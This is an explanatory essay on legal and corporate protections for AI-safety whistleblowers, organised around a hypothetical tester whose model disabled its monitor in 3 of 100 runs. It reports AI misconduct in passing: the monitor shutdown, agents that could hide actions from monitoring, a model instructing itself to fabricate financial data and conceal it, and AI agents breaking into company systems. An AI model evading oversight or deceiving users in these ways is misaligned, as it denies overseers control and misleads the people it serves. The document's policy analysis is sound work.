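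California put its protections for AI whistleblowers in its frontier safety law. If Congress displaced the whole law, it would remove those protections too, unless it made an exception for them. A general whistleblower law like New York's has a better chance of surviving, since it doesn't regulate how anyone builds a model. But Saxena lists exceptions for general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws, not for employment law.

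The June draft had its own whistleblower protections, so a Californian employee might lose one set of rights and gain another. She could even end up better protected, because California's safety provision applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, while a "substantial and specific danger" can be much smaller. Still, in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition of whistleblower groups supported Grassley's bill but said that Congress must never trade it for preemption. The groups feared that Congress would remove state rules without replacing them with strong federal ones. A sentence in the FRONTIER Act preserving state whistleblower law would answer the retaliation part of this objection.

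### Five groups of amendments

AIWI supports Grassley's bill but wants to change it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, divide their proposals into five categories: what people can report, who can report, penalties, remedies and reporting channels.

They would delete the bill's words about a failure to respond appropriately and protect any report of a substantial and specific danger. They write that no other federal whistleblower law has such a condition, and that an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic, as proof that the employee has no protection. They somewhat overstate the burden when they say that she must establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, since the bill requires only a reasonable belief. But the tester has no idea what the engineers did after her test, so even a reasonable belief about their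 response may be hard for her to defend, and deleting the words would solve this problem.

Gitau and colleagues would also protect people who report breaches of state AI laws, because states are regulating AI faster than Congress. Without this, an employee who told officials that her company had broken California's safety law might have no federal protection. They would add protection for people who help a colleague make a report or who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal.

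Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to outside evaluators by covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system or safety information under a written agreement. A METR researcher who works inside Anthropic is METR's employee, so the bill would not stop Anthropic from punishing her for a report, for instance by ending her access. Gitau and colleagues have good precedent for worrying about definitions. Grassley and another senator complained that the Labor Department's narrow reading of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law against corporate fraud, had led to the dismissal of over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases. Many of the complainants had worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010 in response to the senators' protests.

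The proposed penalties are large. A company could pay up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Individuals could pay up to $10,000. Gitau and colleagues reason that a payout of $600,000 is negligible for a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. They also want prison terms of up to a year for managers who knowingly retaliate, and up to five years if the employee had reported a substantial and specific danger. Most AI safety reports would allege such a danger, so the five-year maximum would usually apply. This seems excessive, because a manager who faces five years in prison may hesitate to dismiss someone for good reasons, or try to keep awkward reports from reaching him.

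The remedies category contains five changes:

- Back pay would explicitly include equity. Courts have disagreed about whether to compensate employees for shares that have not yet vested, and in the illustrative calculation this accounts for the difference between $55,000 and zero.
- Courts would presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, unless the employer proved otherwise. California already has such a rule. The reason is that employees rarely have proof of an employer's motive, although someone who expects a poor review could exploit the rule by filing a report first.
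- Withdrawing an employee's visa sponsorship would count as retaliation, and she could get permission to stay and work while her complaint was pending. Many AI researchers depend on their employer for the right to live in the United States, and compensation after deportation comes too late.
- Employers could not use contracts to discourage reports. The bill makes a gag clause unenforceable against a protected report, but an employee who doesn't know this may stay silent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, has a rule against the clauses themselves, and Gitau and colleagues would copy it.
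- An employee could keep her job while the case continued, if there was reasonable cause to believe that the employer had retaliated. Without this, she might wait years for her salary.

The last category would protect some disclosures to the public. An employee could go to the press if she had already reported the problem and nobody had taken adequate action within a reasonable time, if the danger was serious and imminent, or if she reasonably believed that using official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation. The protection would not cover classified information. Gitau and colleagues argue that employees otherwise have to either use channels that may not work or go public without protection.

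Their proposal has an advantage over the Right to Warn letter because a court could review an employee's judgement that the official process had failed. The letter left that judgement to each employee. But the exception for expected retaliation is very wide. Fear of retaliation is the reason for the law, and if a reasonable fear of it is enough to justify going to the press, many employees could skip the regulator.

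AIWI has not settled the matter internally. Ganz and Koch both worked on the amendments, but their best-practice guide, dated the same month, advises against protecting public disclosure because such protection would be unprecedented in the United States. The guide's advice is probably better tactically, since senators who would accept a secure way to report to the government might reject a bill that also protected leaks to newspapers.

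### Choices the guide adds

The best-practice guide covers whistleblower laws generally, and several of its recommendations go beyond the amendments. One concerns "duty speech", the warnings that people give as part of their job. Testers and safety researchers report problems every day, and an employer may argue that such reports are ordinary work, not whistleblowing. Ganz and Koch want the law to protect these reports like any others. Without such a rule, the people with the best evidence could find it harder than other employees to claim protection.

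They would also protect people an employer wrongly suspects of reporting, and close relatives and co-workers it punishes to deter a report. An employee's motive should not matter, since a resentful employee can still be right about a danger. Companies would have to tell staff about their rights every year or display them at work. They would also have to offer an anonymous internal channel, independent of management, and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

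The agencies would have duties too. Ganz and Koch point to the EU's whistleblowing directive, which requires a recipient to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. They think the main reason people don't report is that they expect nothing to happen, so deadlines may matter as much as compensation. Publishing anonymised figures on cases and outcomes would let employees check whether an agency acts on reports.

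### Objections to the government route

A developer could reasonably object that nobody knows what a "danger" is when the product is an AI model. The three runs could be an early sign of disaster or a quirk of the test. Sayidali and colleagues reply that "substantial and specific danger" has been the standard for federal employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before protecting someone. These precedents help, but few of them would help a judge decide how to treat a model that misbehaves 3% of the time. The stronger reply is that a mistaken report to an agency does little harm. Officials spend some time on it and the company has to explain itself, but competitors learn nothing. A vague standard would be much more troubling in a law that protected leaks to the press.

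Agencies may also lack staff who can understand the reports they receive. Ganz and Koch would therefore require technical expertise at any agency that handles AI reports. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers. Until agencies have that kind of help, a report like the tester's may go unread while the company launches the model.

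Another worry is that officials will leak trade secrets themselves. Federal law makes it a crime for officials in executive agencies to disclose them without authority, but hackers can still steal what an agency stores. Trade secrets are less protected in Congress, because the bill protects reports to any member and the Constitution shields members from prosecution and lawsuits over what they say in debates and hearings. The risk is small for a report like the tester's but larger for one about the design of OpenAI's Astra. Congress could reduce the risk by directing design documents to an agency with secure storage and sending members a summary.

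Grassley's bill offers no cash awards, as Legal 500 notes, unlike the SEC's programme for reports of securities fraud. Some people fear that such awards would attract weak claims. The bill's double back pay gives employees little reason to invent a danger, because it goes only to those who have suffered retaliation. Awards would also be hard to adapt to AI safety. The SEC pays informants when their information leads to large penalties, but an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may prevent harm without anyone being penalised.

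The bill's supporters have answered least well the objection that a government can have its own reasons for ignoring or misusing a warning. WLRN reports that in September 2026 President Trump dismissed AI executives' calls for a slowdown and called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax". Three months earlier, according to Lau and colleagues, his administration had imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access, then lifted the controls within the month. Staff might reasonably doubt that federal officials would treat a report about a favoured company the same way as one about a company in dispute with the White House. This is a good reason to protect reports to Congress and state officials as well as to federal agencies, and to keep federal law from displacing state protections.

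## The view that safety information should stay in company channels

Developers would prefer that the safety tester take her three runs to the company and let it decide what to do about them and how much to tell outsiders. This view allows some disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish safety reports, and OpenAI accepts that its staff may write to regulators. But OpenAI also treats giving confidential information to outsiders, including the press, without permission as misconduct, and lists it alongside fraud and bribery.

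### What a leak can give away

A large model's files are bulky and hard to steal, but the idea behind a new design may fit in a text message. A rival or hostile state that learns the idea works can skip the failed experiments that led to it, and the company cannot make the idea secret again. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks in October 2026 in which Anthropic and OpenAI worried that even evaluators they had invited in could pass such knowledge to competitors. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, and another was to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time.

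A leaked design can also make AI more dangerous. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the September article about Astra's design "confused", but he also worried about setting off an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor.

Each additional recipient of confidential safety information is another place attackers could steal it from. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to public models from it and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But developers have security problems too. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also compromised systems at OpenAI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

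Some safety records contain information that people could use to cause harm. The commands in the tester's transcripts are dangerous mainly until an engineer fixes the monitor. But some biological test results may have to stay secret permanently, because there is no similar fix once the public knows how to make a pathogen.

Developers also object that leaked fragments mislead, as the three transcripts would without the other 97. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models and similarly warned that individual cases did not show how often such behaviour happened.

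Finally, the company can act faster than anyone else. The engineers who built a monitor may be able to fix it within days, while a regulator has to learn how it works first. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a trial that OpenAI ran with METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety. The two nonprofits found several holes in the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. By the time they published in October, OpenAI had told them it had patched every hole affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified the fixes. The example supports telling the company first, but it doesn't support telling only the company, because its ability to act quickly doesn't help if managers decide there is nothing to fix.

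### Whether staff write frankly

The candour argument is that people write honestly about danger only if they trust their readers. Suppose the tester wants to write, "This monitor is useless against the new model and we shouldn't launch." If she expects to see that sentence in a newspaper or a lawsuit, she may instead write that "monitor performance varied across conditions", or mention the problem only by phone. The next engineer to search the database then misses the problem, and so does a regulator who demands the records. OpenAI's research leaders also appealed to trust when they defended the October dismissals, writing that they could not do their work "without a high degree of trust" (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'*, 2026).

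The argument is plausible, and aviation has tested it for decades, but there is little direct evidence from AI. The closest case involves two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood, who told readers of their report on the Hugging Face attack that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. Reuters reports that they said this worry shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, although they stood by its findings. So people who expect their reports to be published may write them differently. But METR and Redwood were worried about losing access, which developers control, and keeping more reports private would not remove that worry.

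The candour argument is also a much stronger reason to protect the tester's emails, rough drafts and name than to withhold the fact that the model switched off its monitor in 3 of 100 runs, because publishing that number needn't reveal who said what about it. A company could promise staff never to release their internal messages and still publish every serious test result.

### The channels developers have published

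At OpenAI, what people hear back depends on the kind of report they make. Someone alleging misconduct can report it to a manager, Compliance, human resources, the legal team, security investigators or the anonymous Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and checks that whoever handles it has no conflict of interest. It promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances, then tells the reporter the outcome as far as privacy and the law allow. In some cases, such as alleged retaliation, it may check on the reporter again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

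When an employee raises a safety concern, OpenAI's compliance team reviews it with experts and, if the report was anonymous, tells the employee when the review has ended. But OpenAI sets no deadline for the review, doesn't promise to explain the result, and doesn't mention checking for conflicts of interest in these cases. It warns that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction, which is reasonable, since experts often disagree about AI risks. It also asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was made in good faith, with sound reasoning and meaningful debate, but they can't judge that unless someone tells them the reasoning.

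She could get the deadlines by alleging misconduct instead. An intentional breach of OpenAI's safety policies counts as misconduct, so she could claim that a colleague deliberately hid the three runs. But she has no evidence about anyone's intentions, and she might be accusing an innocent engineer. A better policy would give safety concerns the same 30-day deadline, with a short written reason at the end, and this would add very little burden for OpenAI.

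Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymous reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic also promised a way to take reports about that officer's own conduct to the board. It promised to investigate reports but set no deadline for replying to the people who made them. According to Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, OpenAI's update followed similar steps by Anthropic.

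Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published anything comparable on AI safety reports. On an undated campaign page, AIWI names OpenAI as the only AI company with a public whistleblowing policy, and adds that many employees don't know, understand or trust their employers' policies. A company can have a good channel without publishing its rules, but outsiders then have no reason to believe it works.

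Even a published policy may give staff few rights they can enforce. AIWI points out that such policies create no legal rights unless they explicitly say so and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss employees at will. If OpenAI missed its 30-day deadline, the employee could complain but probably couldn't sue over the delay.

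### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessors are a proposed compromise, since the records stay inside the company but an outsider can report on them. UA.News reports that Anthropic compared its version to stationing government inspectors inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot choose or remove its inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose METR as its assessor.

External evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). The Hugging Face investigation shows why time matters. OpenAI and the evaluators first planned for two days on site, but the work took six days over three visits. A more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the evaluators had flagged gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that there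 was so much material that the evaluators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one evaluator described as often wrong or overconfident.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR what it called "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. OpenAI's summer trial with METR and Redwood was narrower. Its agreement with Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, falls between the two. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) fairly describes that agreement as a pilot towards embedded evaluation.

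| | Anthropic and METR, from October 2026 | OpenAI with METR and Redwood, July to August 2026 | OpenAI and Apollo, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR staff | One researcher from each group, for three weeks | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and systems much like those of Anthropic's risk staff | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
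| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Devices never left the premises | OpenAI approves which staff Apollo talks to, and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | METR decides; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | A broad public summary; OpenAI alone received the full 61 pages and could redact the summary | Two public reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information |
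| Can the evaluator discuss redactions? | Yes, and dispute them publicly | Not independently | Yes, and explain how they affect its conclusions |

The last row matters because readers of a summary can't tell whether a company has removed a server's name or the most alarming result unless the evaluator is free to tell them. According to The Wall Street Journal, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings from the summer trial. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations, and Apollo did receive more. Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work also covers questions it couldn't assess.

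Apollo faces a restriction that isn't in the table. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose the tester is on the approved list and mentions the three runs to Apollo. Apollo can look for the transcripts in the test records and publish if it finds them. Without access to those records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm her account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

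This rule protects OpenAI from office rumours and gives readers better evidence than an unnamed source could. But it works least well for concerns that appear in no document, which are the hardest to establish independently and the ones where a whistleblower is most useful.

OpenAI's other agreements are narrower. METR will study misbehaviour in a single large training run, which OpenAI concedes is less than the broad survey METR proposed. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's tests for behaviour such as deception, and thezvi notes that Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that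 none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no agreed standards for this kind of work yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Anthropic's agreement is the better of the two for the tester. METR could read her report in the database, ask her about it and publish the finding. But METR is so far the only evaluator with these rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps approval rights over new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. This is understandable for a first project, but it also gives a new evaluator a reason to soften its criticism.

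### One evaluation report in four parts

The case for keeping safety information inside the company assumes that the information cannot be separated from secrets. If a company could release every important finding without revealing secrets, fear of rivals and attackers would be a reason to edit reports, but not to withhold them. The tester's report is a convenient example for testing this assumption because it contains four kinds of information.

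| Part | What it contains | Who might exploit it | What the company could release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | The model switched off the monitor in 3 of 100 runs, then finished its task | Hardly anyone | All of it, at launch |
| Test method | The kind of task, the number of runs, the model's permissions, the version of the monitor | Anyone training a model to pass the same test | A description; the exact tasks only to evaluators and regulators |
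| Dangerous detail | The commands that disabled the monitor | Attackers | Nothing until engineers fix the weakness, then perhaps a summary |
| Model design | Changes to the architecture or training that might explain the behaviour | Competitors | Nothing to the public; an explanation to a regulator if the risk depends on it |

The public would learn most of what it needs from the result and a description of the method. These would show that the safeguard had failed, how often, and under what conditions. The company could also disclose how it responded, which might be embarrassing but is seldom a trade secret.

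Developers and evaluators already separate these parts in practice. Readers of the summary from OpenAI's summer trial learned that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored, but not how they could have done so. One of OpenAI's six September reports described a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. Readers can see why that is a problem without knowing the model's architecture. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. So the premise is false for much safety information.

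The argument for keeping safety information in company channels is stronger when the design itself is the danger, and Astra's design is the obvious example. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

Even here, a company could publish how a design change affected supervision without revealing the design. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning catches 90 of 100 planted attempts at sabotage in the old model and 60 in the new one. Readers could see from those numbers that supervision had got worse. Competitors might guess that the design had changed, but they would not learn how to copy it. Readers could not tell from the numbers whether the next model would be worse still, and an expert may need to see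 the design to judge that. Anthropic's agreement leaves this gap, since model architecture is off limits even to METR. A regulator with secure storage would be a better recipient for the design details.

A harder problem is proving a safety claim when some of the evidence is confidential. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the evidence in the company's report did not establish it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) then explained that the report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR had also asked the company more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could state its conclusion without revealing secrets, but readers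 had to trust METR about whether the evidence supported it.

Embedded assessors are most useful for this purpose because they can tell readers whether secret evidence is good, even though they cannot make it public. Their assessments are valuable only if they would say when the evidence is bad, as METR did.

### The company as its own judge

One objection to company channels is that the company judges its own case. The people who decide whether the tester's concern is valid work for a business that profits from the launch. It also decides which staff an evaluator may interview and what to redact. According to ITPro, California alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the company's culture puts growth ahead of safety. No court has tested that claim yet, but if it is even partly true, sending concerns back to the same managers would achieve little.

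The conflict of interest remains when the developer chooses the evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Thezvi objects that none of the four projects in OpenAI's programme checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The tester needs that kind of check, because she already knows what the model did and wants to know whether the company reported it honestly.

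Developers can reasonably reply that they suffer when their models cause harm, so they have their own reasons to want bad news early, and that they understand the context better than anyone outside. They can also point out that evaluators who criticize a developer have not always lost access. METR called Anthropic's published evidence inadequate in May, and five months later Anthropic gave it the widest access of any evaluator. Two people familiar with the talks said that both companies had sought strict control over publication as late as 5 October, though Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. Anthropic had given up any veto by the time it announced the METR agreement ten days later.

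This reply shows that a company can accept independent criticism, but not that it will do so when the criticism threatens an important launch. METR judged the risk in its May review to be very low, so Anthropic could accept the criticism without delaying anything. It would be much harder for the company to accept a finding that its best model was unsafe to release.

OpenAI already follows a better rule when it finds security flaws in other companies' software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI first tells the software's maker privately, so the maker can fix the flaw, and usually waits for consent before going public. But it reserves the right to inform others, including the public, without that consent.

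For the three runs, this rule would give the developer perhaps 30 days to repair the monitor or explain the result. After that, an assessor could publish the finding without the dangerous commands, whether or not the company agreed. Developers would have little reason to object that this exposes their secrets, since the design would stay private. But they could still end the arrangement. Transluce's first project at OpenAI lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, and an evaluator can return only if the company invites it back.

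## What the law protects today

A safety tester who displeases her employer could lose her job, whereas an outside evaluator may just not be invited back. The tester's legal protection depends on where she works, what she reports and whom she tells. American federal law protects railway and food workers who report dangers, but it has no equivalent for AI staff because Congress has not passed Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, so in the United States she would rely mainly on state law.

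### California

The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code as the most important existing protection for staff at frontier developers, most of which are based in the state. The section forbids employers to punish a worker for reporting a breach of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company. The worker needs only reasonable cause to believe that a breach occurred. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that the section also protects people who report something the recipient already knows. That would help the tester, whose managers have presumably seen the three runs.

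The section does not protect someone who reports a danger if no law has been broken. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee would have no claim if she warned the government that her company was lawfully releasing a model that could help someone make a bioweapon.

SB 53, California's frontier safety law, partly fills this gap. It protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The tester almost certainly qualifies because measuring such risks is her job, but a product engineer who reads her write-up probably doesn't. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the labour law blog OnLabor, notes that it is unclear which other employees are covered, and cites a critic's point that contractors, consultants and outside auditors are not.

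A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. Besides the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, the harm has to come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
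- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

A model that switches off its monitor is evading control, at least briefly. But this model was only writing a program on a company server, so the tester would have to explain how the same behaviour could contribute to a disaster of that size.

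SB 53 also protects employees who report a breach of its own rules, and the tester may find this kind of report easier to make. Large developers must publish a summary of the results of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. If her test was part of such an assessment, a summary that omits the three runs may be deficient, and presenting the monitor as a safeguard may be misleading. The company might escape a fine, because SB 53 excuses misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The tester could still be protected, because she only needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rules.

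The company may also have had to report the runs to the state. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to notify California's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour that a test was designed to provoke doesn't count, but the tester had given the model an ordinary programming task. She would find it harder to show deception, because a model that openly turns off a monitor may not have deceived anyone.

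SB 53 protects a covered employee who tells the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. This list omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though the law requires that office to set up a system for the public to report incidents. An employee who used that system to report a danger that breaks no law would apparently have no protection under either California statute. This looks like an oversight, and the legislature could correct it by adding the office to the list.

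Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or a breach. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except for any report that accuses them. This requirement partly makes up for the lack of a path to the board's safety committee, which AIWI found at OpenAI, though a quarterly report may reach directors well after a launch.

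If the company retaliates, the tester can sue. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* lists damages, court orders and legal fees among the possible remedies. The burden of proof is much the same as in Grassley's bill. A judge can issue a temporary order while the case continues if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. In deciding, the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. An appeal does not suspend the order. A quick order may help someone with a mortgage or a work visa more than damages two years later.

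SB 53 doesn't provide double back pay, and its fines of up to $1 million apply to failures such as false statements and missing incident reports, but not to retaliation. It also restricts gag clauses less than the Right to Warn signatories wanted. A developer may not use a contract to stop covered employees from making protected reports, but it can still forbid a departing researcher to criticise the company in public.

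### New York and Illinois

BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that the governor signed the amended version of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and contains no whistleblower protections, but it preserves people's rights under other laws. New York already has a strong general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law.

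According to the text on the New York State Senate's website, section 740 protects employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about conduct they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. It sets no minimum number of deaths. It also applies whether or not making the report is part of the employee's job, which settles the "duty speech" problem that Ganz and Koch raised.

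According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the employee must make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body. This isn't required in some cases, including when the danger is imminent and serious, or when she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows and won't act. The tester could meet the requirement by asking her manager to correct the safety report and allowing a reasonable time for an answer. If she reported a danger that breaks no law, she would be better protected in New York than in California, even though California, unlike New York, has a law written for people like her.

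Illinois has passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, that includes a whistleblower section. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed bill, published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies most of California's whistleblower section almost word for word, including the definition of covered employees and the anonymous channel. It corrects an omission in California's law by adding the state's emergency management agency to the list of those who can receive reports. But it leaves out California's rules on the burden of proof, temporary orders and legal fees, and doesn't create a right to sue. A tester who lost her job for reporting would therefore have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act.

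That Act may protect more reports about AI companies than legislators had in mind. It covers good-faith reports to a government agency, a supervisor or a board member about a substantial and specific danger. It also covers reports to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor tells the employer about the report. An embedded assessor like METR works under a contract with the developer, so a report to one of the assessor's managers might count.

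SB 315 also adds a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that forbids employers from retaliating against someone for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of the new AI law. The sentence doesn't limit who may receive the disclosure. Taken literally, it would protect a tester who told a newspaper that her employer's safety report broke the law. A court might reject this reading, because SB 315 lists the permitted recipients in its main whistleblower section. Relying on the literal reading would be risky for a tester until a court has accepted it.

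### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires each member state to protect people who report breaches of EU law in the areas it covers. It applies to contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. They must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. The Directive provides for three steps:

1. Internal reporting. Companies with at least 50 workers must have a reporting channel.
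2. Reporting to an authority. The Directive encourages people to try the company first but lets them go directly to the authority.
3. Public disclosure, including to the press. This has extra conditions.

A person who has reported to an authority can go public if the authority takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She can go public earlier if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also go public earlier if, in her particular case, reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or probably achieve nothing, for example because officials are colluding with the company.

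The Directive does not protect someone who goes to the press only because she prefers to. Suppose the tester reports to the authorities in January. If nobody has taken appropriate action by April, and officials had no good reason for needing longer, she can speak to a journalist. If the launch is next week, she has to argue that the danger is imminent, and three shutdowns during a harmless programming task would be weak evidence of that.

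The Directive goes further than the American statutes in dealing with documents. Someone who discloses information does not violate a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. Once she shows that she made a report and was then harmed, the employer has to prove that it had a justified reason for its actions.

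eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that, until 2 August 2026, these protections did not automatically apply to reports about the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* reports the European Commission's advice that existing law already covered some AI-related reports, such as those about product safety or privacy. The protections now apply to all reports of breaches of the Act. Authorities also began enforcing the Act on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

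The Directive protects reports of breaches, so it does not cover a report of a danger that is lawful. This limit matters less than it does under section 1102.5, because the AI Act imposes broad safety duties. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* lists duties on incident reporting, cybersecurity and, for models that pose systemic risks, risk assessment and mitigation. A tester who believes that her company ignored a failed safeguard can plausibly call that a breach.

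Anyone professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose models can report to the AI Office through an online tool, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The tool opened in November 2025, as Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reported. Users can write anonymously in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. CADE notes that the AI Office's separate complaint tool is open to people and organisations with no inside connection.

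An American employee can use the EU's whistleblower tool too, but she takes a bigger risk. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reports that Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, compared the tool with American regulators that accept tips from overseas but can do little to protect the people who send them. Similarly, European officials could read a San Francisco tester's transcripts but probably couldn't get her job back if she were fired. SB 53 wouldn't protect her either, because the recipients it lists include federal authorities but no foreign ones.

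### The United Kingdom

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 matters especially to staff at Google DeepMind, which is based in London. It protects employees, agency workers and many contractors who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a listed kind of wrongdoing or danger, including crimes, breaches of legal obligations, and dangers to any individual's health or safety. A disclosure about a danger can therefore qualify even if the danger is lawful, affects only one person and has not yet hurt anyone.

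The conditions for protection get stricter as a worker takes the information further from her employer. If she tells her employer, she needs only the reasonable beliefs already described. She can also tell a "prescribed person", one of the officials and public bodies on a government list, if she reasonably believes that the information is substantially true and within that recipient's remit. The list includes the Health and Safety Executive, the Information Commissioner and members of Parliament, but Britain has no dedicated AI regulator. The tester would have to work out whose remit covers a model that disables its monitor. If she chose wrongly, she would have to meet the stricter conditions for telling outsiders.

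To tell a journalist, she must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in all the circumstances. One of the following must also apply:

- She has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.
- She reasonably expects her employer to punish her if she tells either of them.
- There is no prescribed person for the subject, and she reasonably expects her employer to hide or destroy the evidence if she tells it.

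If the problem is exceptionally serious, none of the three has to apply, but the other conditions still do. An employment tribunal decides whether she acted reasonably, considering, among other things, whom she told and how her employer responded to any earlier report. The tribunal provides the outside check that the Right to Warn letter lacked, but the tester takes a risk because she learns its decision only after she has spoken.

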